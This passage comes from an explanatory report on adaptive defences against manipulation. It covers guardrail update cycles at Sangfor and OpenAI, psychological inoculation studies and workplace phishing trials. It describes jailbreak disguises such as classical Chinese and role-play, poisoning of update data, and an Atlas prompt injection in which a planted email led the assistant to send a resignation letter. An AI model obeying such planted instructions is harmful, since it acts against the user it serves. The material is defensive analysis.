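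A typical round takes 16 hours. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming and describing the threat, and the system then takes about 5 hours to write examples, 3 to check them and 6 to train. The extra stage adds about 8 hours, for a total of 24. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand.

### Fifteen threats in two months

Over two months, 15 new threats required an update, an average of 7.5 a month, and the system dealt with 14 of them without further help. Sangfor's staff could previously handle three or four a month, so they would have left seven to nine of the 15 open. In the queue model, such a backlog grows without limit. The automated system could complete about 30 rounds a month even if it ran them one at a time and each took 24 hours.

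The comparison may slightly overstate the new system's advantage. A company that can fix more threats has more reason to look for them and to list similar ones separately, so Sangfor might not have recorded 15 under the old process.

The failure involved an attack in a language with little written material online. The AI models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. An attacker who learned of this gap could concentrate on it, so the gap is more serious than a failure rate of one in 15 suggests.

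Response time is also longer than 16 to 24 hours, because that count starts only when staff begin confirming a threat. Suppose a jailbreak circulates for ten days before anyone at Sangfor notices it. Cutting the repair from 65 hours to 20 would reduce the total from 12.7 days to 10.8, or by about 15%. Each new version must also pass a review before release. Ming and colleagues say the pace now depends on this review and on how quickly new threats are discovered, but they don't report how long either takes.

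### Retention and transfer in Sangfor's scores

Ming and colleagues published scores for six of the 15 threats. They tested every version of the guardrail on all six, including threats it had not yet trained on, so the results separate retention from transfer. The test examples come mostly from real traffic and played no part in training. The table gives F1 scores, with the threats in the order in which the guardrail learned them:

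| Threat | First version | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | After round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| 2. False claims about which country owns a territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| 3. Misinformation about physical harm | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| 4. Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
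| 5. Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| 6. Requests in mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The guardrail retained what it had learned about earlier threats very well. Its score for classical Chinese fell by only 0.41 points over five rounds of training on other threats. The score for gambling fell by 0.41 points over two rounds and the score for role-play by 0.57 over one, while scores for the two kinds of misinformation stayed level or rose slightly. But as with TIM and DACE, the guardrail was still training on its old examples, and the record covers only a few months. The tests also used the original attacks, so they don't show how well the guardrail would resist whatever the attackers tried next.

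Transfer was much weaker. The score for mathematical symbols rose from 57.95 to 68.67 over five rounds on other threats, then jumped to 97.00 after its own. For the five threats that had to wait their turn, earlier rounds added 6.7 points on average and the threat's own round added 36.3:

| Threat | Earlier rounds | Gain from earlier rounds | Gain from its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | 1 | 3.06 | 74.36 |
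| Misinformation about physical harm | 2 | 9.04 | 29.21 |
| Help with gambling | 3 | 7.55 | 38.64 |
| Role-play | 4 | 3.20 | 11.11 |
| Mathematical symbols | 5 | 10.72 | 28.33 |

The smallest gains may be noise, because a round of training on one threat sometimes lowered the score on another that had not been trained on yet, by as much as 2.6 points. The larger gains are harder to explain as noise, but they don't follow any obvious similarity between threats. Training on classical Chinese raised the score for misinformation about physical harm by 10 points. Training on false claims about territory, the other kind of misinformation, then lowered that score by 1 point. Mathematical symbols are a disguise, like classical Chinese and role-play, but their biggest single gain came from the round on territory.

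Much transfer was unlikely for some of these threats. The first version scored 21.56 on false claims about territory because nobody had trained it to block them. Which claims count as harmful depends partly on the rules of the country where Sangfor sells its product, and a guardrail can't learn a new rule from examples of gambling or role-play. Mathematical symbols are a better test of transfer between manipulation tactics, because they disguise the kinds of requests the guardrail had already been trained to block.

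Training on a disguise transferred well to other versions of it. Ming and colleagues recreated a published attack for each of the three disguises and left these attacks out of training. The score on the matching attack rose from 74.84 to 93.96 in the round on classical Chinese, from 88.63 to 97.97 in the round on role-play, and from 77.30 to 92.36 in the round on mathematical symbols. This fits the laboratory experiments, in which a few examples protected well against close variants but much less reliably against unrelated attacks.

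Practising known threats may even have reduced transfer to new ones. In the round on role-play, the extra stage of reinforcement learning raised the scores for all five threats learned so far. But the score for mathematical symbols, which the guardrail had not yet trained on, was lower with that stage (68.67) than without it (73.19). This happened in a single round, so it could be chance.

Repairs showed no sign of getting faster over the six rounds, as they might have if adaptation had accumulated. The first and fifth rounds needed the extra stage and took 24 hours, and the others took about 16. However, six rounds are too few to reveal a gradual improvement.

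F1 scores don't fully show what the guardrail learned. The first version scored 84.13 on role-play even though it blocked two thirds of the harmless requests. As in AdaptiveGuard's original tests, a filter that blocked everything would have scored about 80. After its own round, the guardrail still caught 98% of harmful role-play requests and blocked only 1.7% of harmless ones, so it had mostly learned which requests to allow.

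The updates did not damage the guardrail's general performance. Its average F1 score on six public test collections was 85.3 before the first update and 86.8 after the sixth.

### Threats that don't look unusual

AdaptiveGuard, the system developed with an Australian toll-road operator, updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. Ming and colleagues tried it on the same six threats:

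| Threat | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's guardrail after round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 93.59 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 18.80 | 99.12 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.05 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 86.35 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 94.49 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical symbols | 92.52 | 97.00 |

AdaptiveGuard did reasonably well on the disguises and on gambling. Its detector did not flag the two kinds of misinformation as unusual, so it never started an update for either. A false claim about a territory can be contained in an ordinary question about something trivial, with no wording that looks like an attack.

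For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. The researchers still gave AdaptiveGuard all of them, along with the harmless examples that Sangfor's system had written, so AdaptiveGuard would probably have done worse on its own. But the comparison favours Sangfor's system on the misinformation, because staff had already identified those threats for it. A company that relied on AdaptiveGuard could also have customers report missed threats.

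The phone company would have the same difficulty with the "hello" text. A detector that looks for strange messages would not flag it, so the company would have to wait for victims to report what happened later.

### OpenAI's update for the Atlas browser

Sangfor's cycle starts after a threat has reached its customers. OpenAI tries to start the cycle earlier for Atlas, a web browser with an AI assistant that can read pages, click and type for the user. On 22 December 2025, the company announced a security update in response to a new class of prompt injections that its own AI attacker had found.

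Like GPT-Red, this attacker can test and revise an injection before submitting it. It runs these tests on a simulated copy of the assistant. It can also read the assistant's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users, so it has more information than an outside attacker would. In one successful attack, it placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant found the email and sent the letter.

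OpenAI trained a new version of the assistant on the attacks that worked and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. Attacks can reveal weaknesses in the monitoring or in the assistant's standing instructions, and engineers can fix these without retraining the model. If OpenAI finds outsiders using a new tactic, it can respond in the same way.

Some of the AI attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. If criminals would later have found the same strategies, users were protected before the first real attack. But nobody can tell which of these strategies criminals would have found, or how many they will find that the AI attacker missed.

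The announcement gives no success rates before and after the update, no repair time and no rate of wrongly refused tasks. It documents ordinary adaptation but can't show how well it worked or whether earlier updates made this one easier. OpenAI's later results for GPT-Red are more informative, although they come from tests, not live use. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved".

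### Keeping false lessons out of the cycle

When a defence learns from attacks, attackers have some influence over what it learns. *Rapid Poison* found that attackers can corrupt the data used in such update cycles, so that the updated filter blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones. As a safeguard, Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat before a round begins, but Ming and colleagues report no test of how well this works against someone trying to deceive the reviewer.

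## Experiments on teaching people to resist manipulation

After each update, Sangfor can replay old attacks against its guardrail to find any it no longer catches. Psychologists test people in a similar way. They teach one group about a manipulation tactic, give another group an unrelated task, and later show both groups examples of the tactic. But people also learn from taking a test, so researchers who want to know how quickly a lesson fades often need a new group for each delay between lesson and test.

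### Two theories of how people learn

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. He found that a few opposing arguments could weaken these beliefs, and suggested that this was because people had never practised defending them. According to his *inoculation theory*, warning people that a belief will be attacked makes them feel threatened, which gives them a reason to prepare. Showing them a weakened version of the attack, together with a refutation, then gives them practice in answering it.

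*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate study that used both parts of inoculation. Researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change and gave them facts and arguments against the false claims. They then showed participants the claims at full strength. The lesson partly protected them. McGuire took the name "inoculation" from vaccination, but the theory doesn't depend on a close resemblance to biological immune memory.

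The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published a broader theory in 1994. According to their *persuasion knowledge model*, people learn about persuasion tactics over a lifetime, from experience, conversation and the media. Once someone recognises an action as a tactic, it affects them differently. For example, a shopper may enjoy a salesman's compliment until she hears him say the same thing to the next customer.

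The model also covers what people know about the subject and about whoever is trying to persuade them. A driver who knows that her toll company never sends texts can dismiss a toll text without recognising any tactic in it.

Inoculation theory explains how one lesson can prepare people for an attack. The persuasion knowledge model describes how people adapt over time, and also suggests how that adaptation could go wrong. For example, a bank customer who has learned to associate urgency with scams may ignore a genuine warning from the bank.

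### How long a lesson lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. The researchers, some of whom worked at Jigsaw, a part of Google, registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Over 5 million YouTube users had already seen inoculation videos of the kind tested, but earlier research had followed the videos' effect for only 24 hours.

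In the first experiment, some participants read a text explaining that scientists agree humans are causing climate change and warning about false petitions that suggest otherwise. Participants then saw such a petition, either at once or after about 8 or 29 days, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are changing the climate (the correct answer is 97%). Among those who had not read the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among those who saw the petition right after reading the text, the average rose from 85% to 92%. Some of that gain may be simple recall, because they had just read about the consensus.

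In the second experiment, people played *Bad News*, a browser game in which the player spreads false stories on a simulated social network. It teaches six tactics, including conspiracy theories and attacks on opponents. Participants then rated how reliable they found misleading posts.

The other three experiments used short videos about emotionally manipulative language. Participants rated how manipulative ten social media posts were. The researchers had written a neutral and a manipulative version of each post, and each participant saw one version at random.

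The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.74 means a randomly chosen trained person does better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 70% of the time. The figure is 58% for a *d* of 0.28, and it would be 50% if training had no effect.

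| Lesson | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in eight days, then declined more slowly. It was 0.28 after 29 days, but would have been about 0.07 if it had kept shrinking at the initial rate. The evidence that any effect remained by then is fairly weak, since a second analysis found the data only about twice as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

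The game lost more than two thirds of its effect in nine days. But nearly half the participants dropped out before the last test, and the groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220. The effect after nine days could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.50, so some of it may have lasted.

Maertens and colleagues write that, without a booster, the videos' effects lost statistical significance within two weeks. Yet their fifth experiment found a clear effect after 29 days in people who had seen no second lesson. All participants had rated posts immediately after the first video, and the researchers count this test as a kind of booster. A viewer who sees the video as an advertisement and scrolls on gets no such practice, so the claim that a 30-second video can protect people for a month applies best to people who use the lesson straight away.

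The fifth experiment also lost 60% of its participants between the first test and the last. Dropout rates differed by no more than ten percentage points between groups, which limits the risk of an unfair comparison. But the people who stayed may have been more conscientious than most viewers.

### Memory or motivation

A lesson's effect could fade because people forget what it taught or because they stop caring. The fifth experiment tried to separate these explanations. Nine days after the inoculation video, each participant watched one of four follow-up videos. One repeated the original. A "threat" video used emotional music and warned of manipulation without explaining how it works. A "memory" video explained the tactic again but left out the music and the warnings. The fourth video was unrelated.

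After 29 days, everyone took a 12-point quiz on the original lesson and rated their motivation to resist misinformation on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Second video | Quiz score, compared with irrelevant video | Motivation, compared with irrelevant video | Resistance, compared with untrained people (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | – | – | 0.23 |
| Threat | +0.20 | +0.03 | 0.26 |
| Repeat of the original | +0.66 | +0.09 | 0.25 |
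| Memory | +0.54 | +0.17 | 0.44 |

Only the repeat and the memory video significantly improved quiz scores, and no video significantly raised motivation. Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main reason protection lasts, and that motivation helps people remember.

The memory video's result supports this, but other results suggest that remembering a lesson isn't always enough to apply it. The repeat improved memory at least as much as the memory video but added almost nothing to resistance. A second reading of the climate text greatly improved memory, but the extra resistance compared with a single reading was not statistically significant. A five-minute booster game also improved memory without a statistically significant effect on resistance.

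The experiment provides even less evidence about motivation. The threat video failed to raise it, so the experiment couldn't test whether more motivated people would have resisted for longer. The team also used a statistical model to trace the lessons' effects through memory and motivation, and memory was the better predictor in all five studies. But the model can't fully rule out the possibility that attentive people both remember more and judge posts more carefully.

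### What the reviewers objected to

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee thought it unfair to compare lessons that fade within weeks to vaccines that work for years, and suggested calling the lessons "providing information" or "gaming". Maertens and colleagues replied that they kept the term "inoculation" because it has described this procedure since the 1960s. But they added a statement that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

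The same referee objected to calling 30 days "long-term". The authors replied that memory researchers use the term for anything longer than a few seconds. They also predicted that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months, but no participant in their experiments received more than one.

John Banas, a specialist in inoculation theory, praised the work but doubted that the threat video could have succeeded. In the theory, a threat motivates people to think through a refutation, and this video gave them nothing to think through. The authors accepted the point and added it to the paper.

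Another referee pointed out that the video experiments measured whether people could spot manipulative features, which true stories can also have. The lesson used the example of a headline that changes a "serious" accident to a "horrific" one. Someone who distrusts the "horrific" headline, as the video taught, could wrongly conclude that a true story is false.

### Better judgement or more distrust?

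A person who believes fewer false headlines after a lesson may have become better at telling true headlines from false ones, or may just believe less of everything. We can't tell which happened from the *Bad News* result above, because it covers only ratings of misleading posts.

*Signal detection theory*, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, provides a separate measure for each. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell true from false. *Response bias* is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false", much like the threshold of a filter. Both come from two percentages. The hit rate (HR) is the share of true headlines that someone judges true, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of false headlines that they judge true. A true headline that they reject, which would be a false positive for a scam filter, is called a miss here. Pfänder and Altay (2025),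 in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the standard formulas for discrimination, d′, and response bias, c:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × (z(HR) + z(FAR))

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means people tend to answer "false", and a negative c means they tend to answer "true".

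Here are invented results for a woman who takes one of two courses:

| | True headlines judged true | False headlines judged true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After course A | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After course B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Both courses halve the share of false headlines that she believes, so they would look equally effective in a study that used only false headlines. But course A has only made her more suspicious. Suppose 95 of every 100 headlines she sees are true. Each course stops her from believing one false headline, but course A also makes her reject 19 more true ones, while course B doesn't make her reject any more.

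Her extra suspicion could still be worthwhile against scams, where falling for one can cost a person's savings and ignoring a real message may cost only a late fee. Extra suspicion is harder to defend for news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that rejecting good evidence about vaccines can do more harm than believing a false story about phone masts. Many people may also be too suspicious already. Pfänder and Altay report that in 203 of 303 comparisons, people made more errors on true news than on false news.

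Subtracting one average rating from the other doesn't solve the problem. Someone who judges 98% of true headlines and 83% of false ones to be true has nearly the same d′ as the woman before her course, but a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 40. If this person became more sceptical and reached 80% and 40%, the gap would grow by 25 points with almost no change in discrimination. Higham and two co-authors warn that researchers have mistaken such changes for better judgement.

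When people rate headlines on a scale, researchers can treat each point on the scale as a threshold and combine the results in the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every true headline was rated higher than every false one.

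### The evidence on each side

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, in this way. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players rated both as less credible after the games but got no better at telling them apart.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, reached the same result with new data. Four teams of undergraduates repeated an earlier experiment on *Bad News* with 353 participants in total. The original had used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, so the teams used 24 false and 8 true. Belief in the false tweets fell after the game (*d* = 0.58), as in the original, but so did belief in the true ones (*d* = 0.51). Players of the control game, Tetris, showed no such drop. The data favoured, by about eight to one, the hypothesis that *Bad News* did not improve players'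 ability to tell true tweets from false ones.

One study of 1,002 people in India found that they were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing the game (*d* = 0.45). All the participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the sets in reverse order. The average AUC, which measures how well people tell true from false, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Response bias, the general tendency to rate headlines as true or as false, did not change significantly either, so the game seems to have had little effect here. The test was small, though, with two true and six false headlines in each set, and it had no control group.

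In the broadest reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this strong evidence but notes that all the experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines with warning signs more obvious than in real life, adding more of them would not remove it.

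By contrast, a preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and finds that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call any information false, without making them better at telling true information from false. A further analysis found that people were better at this three to four weeks later, but also more suspicious. A lesson seems unlikely to need weeks to start working, so the improvement may have appeared because more careful people came back for the late test.

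Paying people for correct answers did improve discrimination in that analysis, without making them more suspicious. This suggests people often have the knowledge they need but don't use it. If so, motivation when making a judgement may matter more than the booster experiments imply.

The results may differ partly because the training differed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham studied only games, while the preprint includes forms of training that have little to do with inoculation. An older meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies of many kinds and found that inoculation made false information less credible (*d* = −0.36) and real information more credible (*d* = 0.20). But Seabrooke and colleagues note that in the studies this meta-analysis shares with the 2023 reanalysis, the effects on real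 news were largely negative.

Tests by independent researchers suggest that *Bad News* on its own increases distrust or has no effect, rather than improving judgement. The evidence for videos is stronger, especially when people rate neutral and manipulative versions of the same stories, but viewers learn to recognise manipulative language, which is not the same as falsehood.

The game may fail because it teaches people what false news looks like but little about true news. Guardrail engineers address the same problem by adding harmless examples to the training data. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback after the game (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). In one of their experiments, with 2,558 participants, the group that did the exercises got slightly better at telling true news from false (*d* = 0.06),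 while the group that only played did not. Seabrooke and colleagues consider an effect of this size negligible.

### New topics and new tactics

From the start, inoculation researchers tested whether protection transferred to arguments people had not been taught to refute. In 1961, McGuire taught people to refute some arguments against a belief, then attacked the belief with either those arguments or different ones. The early experiments found that learning to refute one set of arguments also gave some protection against others.

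The video experiments test whether learning transfers to new topics. People learned about emotional language from a video and then recognised it in written posts on subjects the video had not covered. Updated guardrails do something similar when they catch a new request disguised in a known way. The climate text in the first experiment by Maertens and colleagues doesn't test transfer to new topics, since the lesson and the attack concerned the same false claim.

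Recognising an untaught tactic is harder. The lessons and test posts concentrated on emotional language, although Maertens and colleagues write that the videos protected people against a wide range of techniques, so the results are much better evidence of protection on new topics than against new tactics. For instance, the "hello" text contains no emotional language, so a person who had learned only to spot such language would have no reason to suspect it.

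A study led by Biddlestone tested three videos with 1,583 people. Each video explained a different manipulation tactic: polarisation, conspiracy theories or fake experts. Each helped people notice manipulative content that used that tactic, without changing how they rated honest content, but only the polarisation video significantly improved their ability to tell the two apart. The gain can be too small to measure reliably, even for a tactic that people have just learned about.

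*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found a narrow benefit even within a single topic. People who had a lesson on judging accuracy got slightly better at recognising false statements that argue for delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11, on a scale similar to *d*). They did not improve on true statements that argue for delay, or on true or false statements in favour of climate action. This analysis was exploratory, so the gain needs confirmation.

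Games about vaccines have had mixed results in teaching people to resist vaccine misinformation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three trials with 2,326 people, which found that a game called *Bad Vaxx* helped players distinguish vaccine misinformation from other content. The version in which players fight misinformation worked better than the one in which they spread it. But *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* found no clinically significant difference between the effects of another game and those of an unrelated video.

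None of these experiments measured accumulated adaptation. *Bad News* teaches six tactics in one sitting, so it can't show whether learning the first five makes the sixth easier to learn. RapidResponseBench has the same limitation. Boosters go over a tactic people have already studied, so they test retention. To test accumulation, researchers could teach one group several tactics over a few months and another group none, then show both groups a tactic neither had studied. They would also need to include honest messages, to check whether months of lessons about manipulation had made the first group suspicious of those too.

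### Faces and voices made by AI

Lessons about manipulative language depend on the manipulation being visible in the message. A call in a cloned voice may contain no suspicious language and still deceive a listener who believes a relative is speaking. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that in about four out of five comparisons, people thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person. They recognised AI-generated voices as artificial in only about 60% of cases.

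Brief practice doesn't necessarily help people recognise AI-generated speech. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 people to tell it from human speech and recorded their brain activity, as reported in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. The training changed the brain's responses to the recordings, but the participants did not get better at telling the two kinds of speech apart. With so few people, the study could have missed a small improvement.

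In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, 184 people judged real and AI-generated faces online, and some had a short training session partway through. Afterwards, the trained group's accuracy was 2.79 percentage points higher than the control group's and 3.69 points higher than it had been before the session. The trained group got better at detecting AI-generated faces but worse at recognising real ones, so the training probably worked partly by making people more suspicious. Most faces people see outside an experiment are real, so the training could cause more errors there than it prevents.

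Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, developed a lesson that draws attention to *rendering artefacts*, small mistakes that AI models make when they create an image. Their participants were 283 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and 381 people of ordinary ability. The super-recognisers were better at detecting artificial faces. The lesson gives people something definite to look for, but it loses its value once a new image generator stops making those mistakes. The SpamAssassin rules lost their effect in the same way when spammers changed their messages.

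Seabrooke and colleagues favour *inductive learning*, in which people judge many examples, find out after each one whether they were right, and work out the differences for themselves. They report that in another of their experiments this markedly improved people's ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. The method could also adapt to new generators, because teachers would need only new, correctly labelled images, not an explanation of what gives the fakes away. Learners would still need more practice whenever the fakes changed.

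## Workplace trials of phishing training

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails, such as a fake parking fine, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) calls this *embedded training* and traces it to the idea that people learn well right after a mistake.

As with filters, people may do better against a later attack only because it was easier to spot. A fair test therefore needs a control group that gets the same emails but no training.

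### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare provider. The provider sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in total. It randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. When employees clicked, those in the control group saw only an error page, those in two groups saw a fixed page of advice, and those in the other two had to answer questions about an example email. Within each pair, one group got a general lesson and the other got a lesson about the email they had just clicked.

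Averaged over the ten emails, 13.76% of the control group and 12.04% of the training groups clicked. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the training groups, after adjustment for the email, the month and the employee's earlier clicks. The difference is statistically significant but small, and none of the four kinds of lesson was clearly the best.

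The choice of email mattered far more. These are the click rates for six of the ten, with the four training groups averaged:

| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

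An attacker who switched from the login email to the vacation email would gain far more clicks than the training prevented. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who first clicked on the eighth email.

The 1.7-point average may understate the benefit to people who saw a lesson, because it includes members of the training groups who hadn't seen one. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, so about nine in ten members of these groups had still seen no lesson when the second email arrived.

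UC San Diego Health also requires a yearly security course, much of it about phishing. If the course helped but its effect faded, as with the inoculation lessons, employees who had just finished it should have clicked less. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between clicking and time since the course. Everyone has to take the course, though, so they could not compare employees who had taken it with any who never had.

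### Ten seconds on the lesson

The roughly 15,800 people in the training groups opened 15,332 lessons, about one each in eight months. They spent ten seconds or less on more than half of these lessons. Depending on the type of lesson, they closed 37% to 51% immediately, although software that blocks tracking may have made some visits look shorter than they were. They completed only 24% of the lessons they opened. Completion was 23% for first lessons and 24% for later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to explain the low rate.

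Volunteers in earlier laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the training material, and in one case 15 minutes. Ho and colleagues think this helps explain why those studies found larger benefits.

Employees who had completed at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had seen interactive lessons without completing any. If 12% of the second group clicked, about 10% of the first would have. But employees chose whether to finish, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Ho and colleagues point out that if careful people simply finish their lessons and also click less, those who completed a fixed page should have clicked less too, and they didn't. That argument isn't decisive, because finishing a fixed page only required pressing a button, while finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, which may have singled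 out more careful people.

Completing more lessons didn't clearly help either. Each additional interactive lesson had no statistically significant effect. With fixed pages, each additional completed lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, perhaps because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several. This is the closest the trial came to testing whether people adapt as lessons accumulate, and it showed no sign that they do.

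### Two more trials with control groups

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that lessons made employees more susceptible to phishing. They worked with a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT, which sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months (one passage of the paper gives 14,773, but the totals fit the lower number). Half the employees were shown a lesson if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. The company didn't check whether they read it.

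The half with lessons clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the half without. They also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155. Lain and colleagues suspect that the lesson made people feel protected. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

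In the third trial, everyone in the training groups had a lesson before the test. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. One group watched videos and took a quiz, a second also practised on example emails, and a control group had no training until after the study. Each employee then got one simulated phishing email within three months.

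Security staff graded the emails as easy, medium or hard with the *Phish Scale*, a NIST method based on the number of visible warning signs in an email and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Hard emails have few warning signs and a plausible story. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Training made no significant difference overall.

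| Trial | When employees saw the lesson | Click rate without training | Click rate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | After clicking | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Lain and colleagues | After a dangerous action | about 5.2% | about 6.1% |
| Rozema and Davis | Before the test | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The third paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The control group had only 462 people because the firm had to train most of its staff to meet regulations. With a group that small, the training could plausibly have changed the click rate by anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of 3.5. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health, but it makes a large one unlikely.

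Training may also have worked differently on different emails. Its effect was 9 to 10 points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones, partly because trained employees seem to have clicked on the easy ones more often than untrained employees did. The overall pattern for clicks has a p-value of 0.014, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, although Rozema and Davis call it non-significant. Dividing 462 people among three levels of difficulty leaves few in each, so an employer would need to see the trial repeated with a larger control group before relying on this result.

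### Studies with better results

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) tested whether lessons work when employees have to finish them. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group. Throughout 2024, the companies sent simulated phishing emails about once a month, up to ten per person. An employee who fell for one had to complete a short lesson before going back to work.

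In January, before these lessons began, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. In the last quarter of the year, an average of 4.2% did. The decline was similar whether the emails played on fear, curiosity or another emotion, as one would expect if employees had become more careful in general.

But the study had no untrained control group, so something other than the lessons may explain the improvement. The 31 emails had success rates ranging from 0% to 36%, and different employees got different ones each month. Holidays also affected the figures, since the lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many people were away. The companies also ran a yearly course and two general security sessions during the year.

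Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the employees who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. Chance alone could produce such a figure. If nobody learned anything and every employee had a 5.1% chance (the average for the year) of falling for each of ten emails, about 41% would fall for at least one, and 78% of those would fall for exactly one.

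When many employees had just joined the companies, these newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but fell for about 25% of the successful attacks. Staff who had been in the programme for longer may have learned from it, but they also knew better what a real message from their own personnel department looks like, which they could pick up at work without any phishing training.

Better evidence for immediate feedback comes from Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), who report in *Phishing feedback* that it improved security in an experiment with around 11,000 employees of a large US company. How a company delivers the lesson may also matter. Researchers at the University of South Florida (2025) found in large-scale experiments that employees learned better when everyone got an explanation after the exercise, including those who hadn't clicked. They warn that people who are corrected as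 soon as they click may become defensive. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found that embedded training helped a little, but Ho and colleagues note that it helped no more than emails warning staff of consequences if they failed another test. Most of the training's benefit may therefore come from reminding staff that phishing exists.

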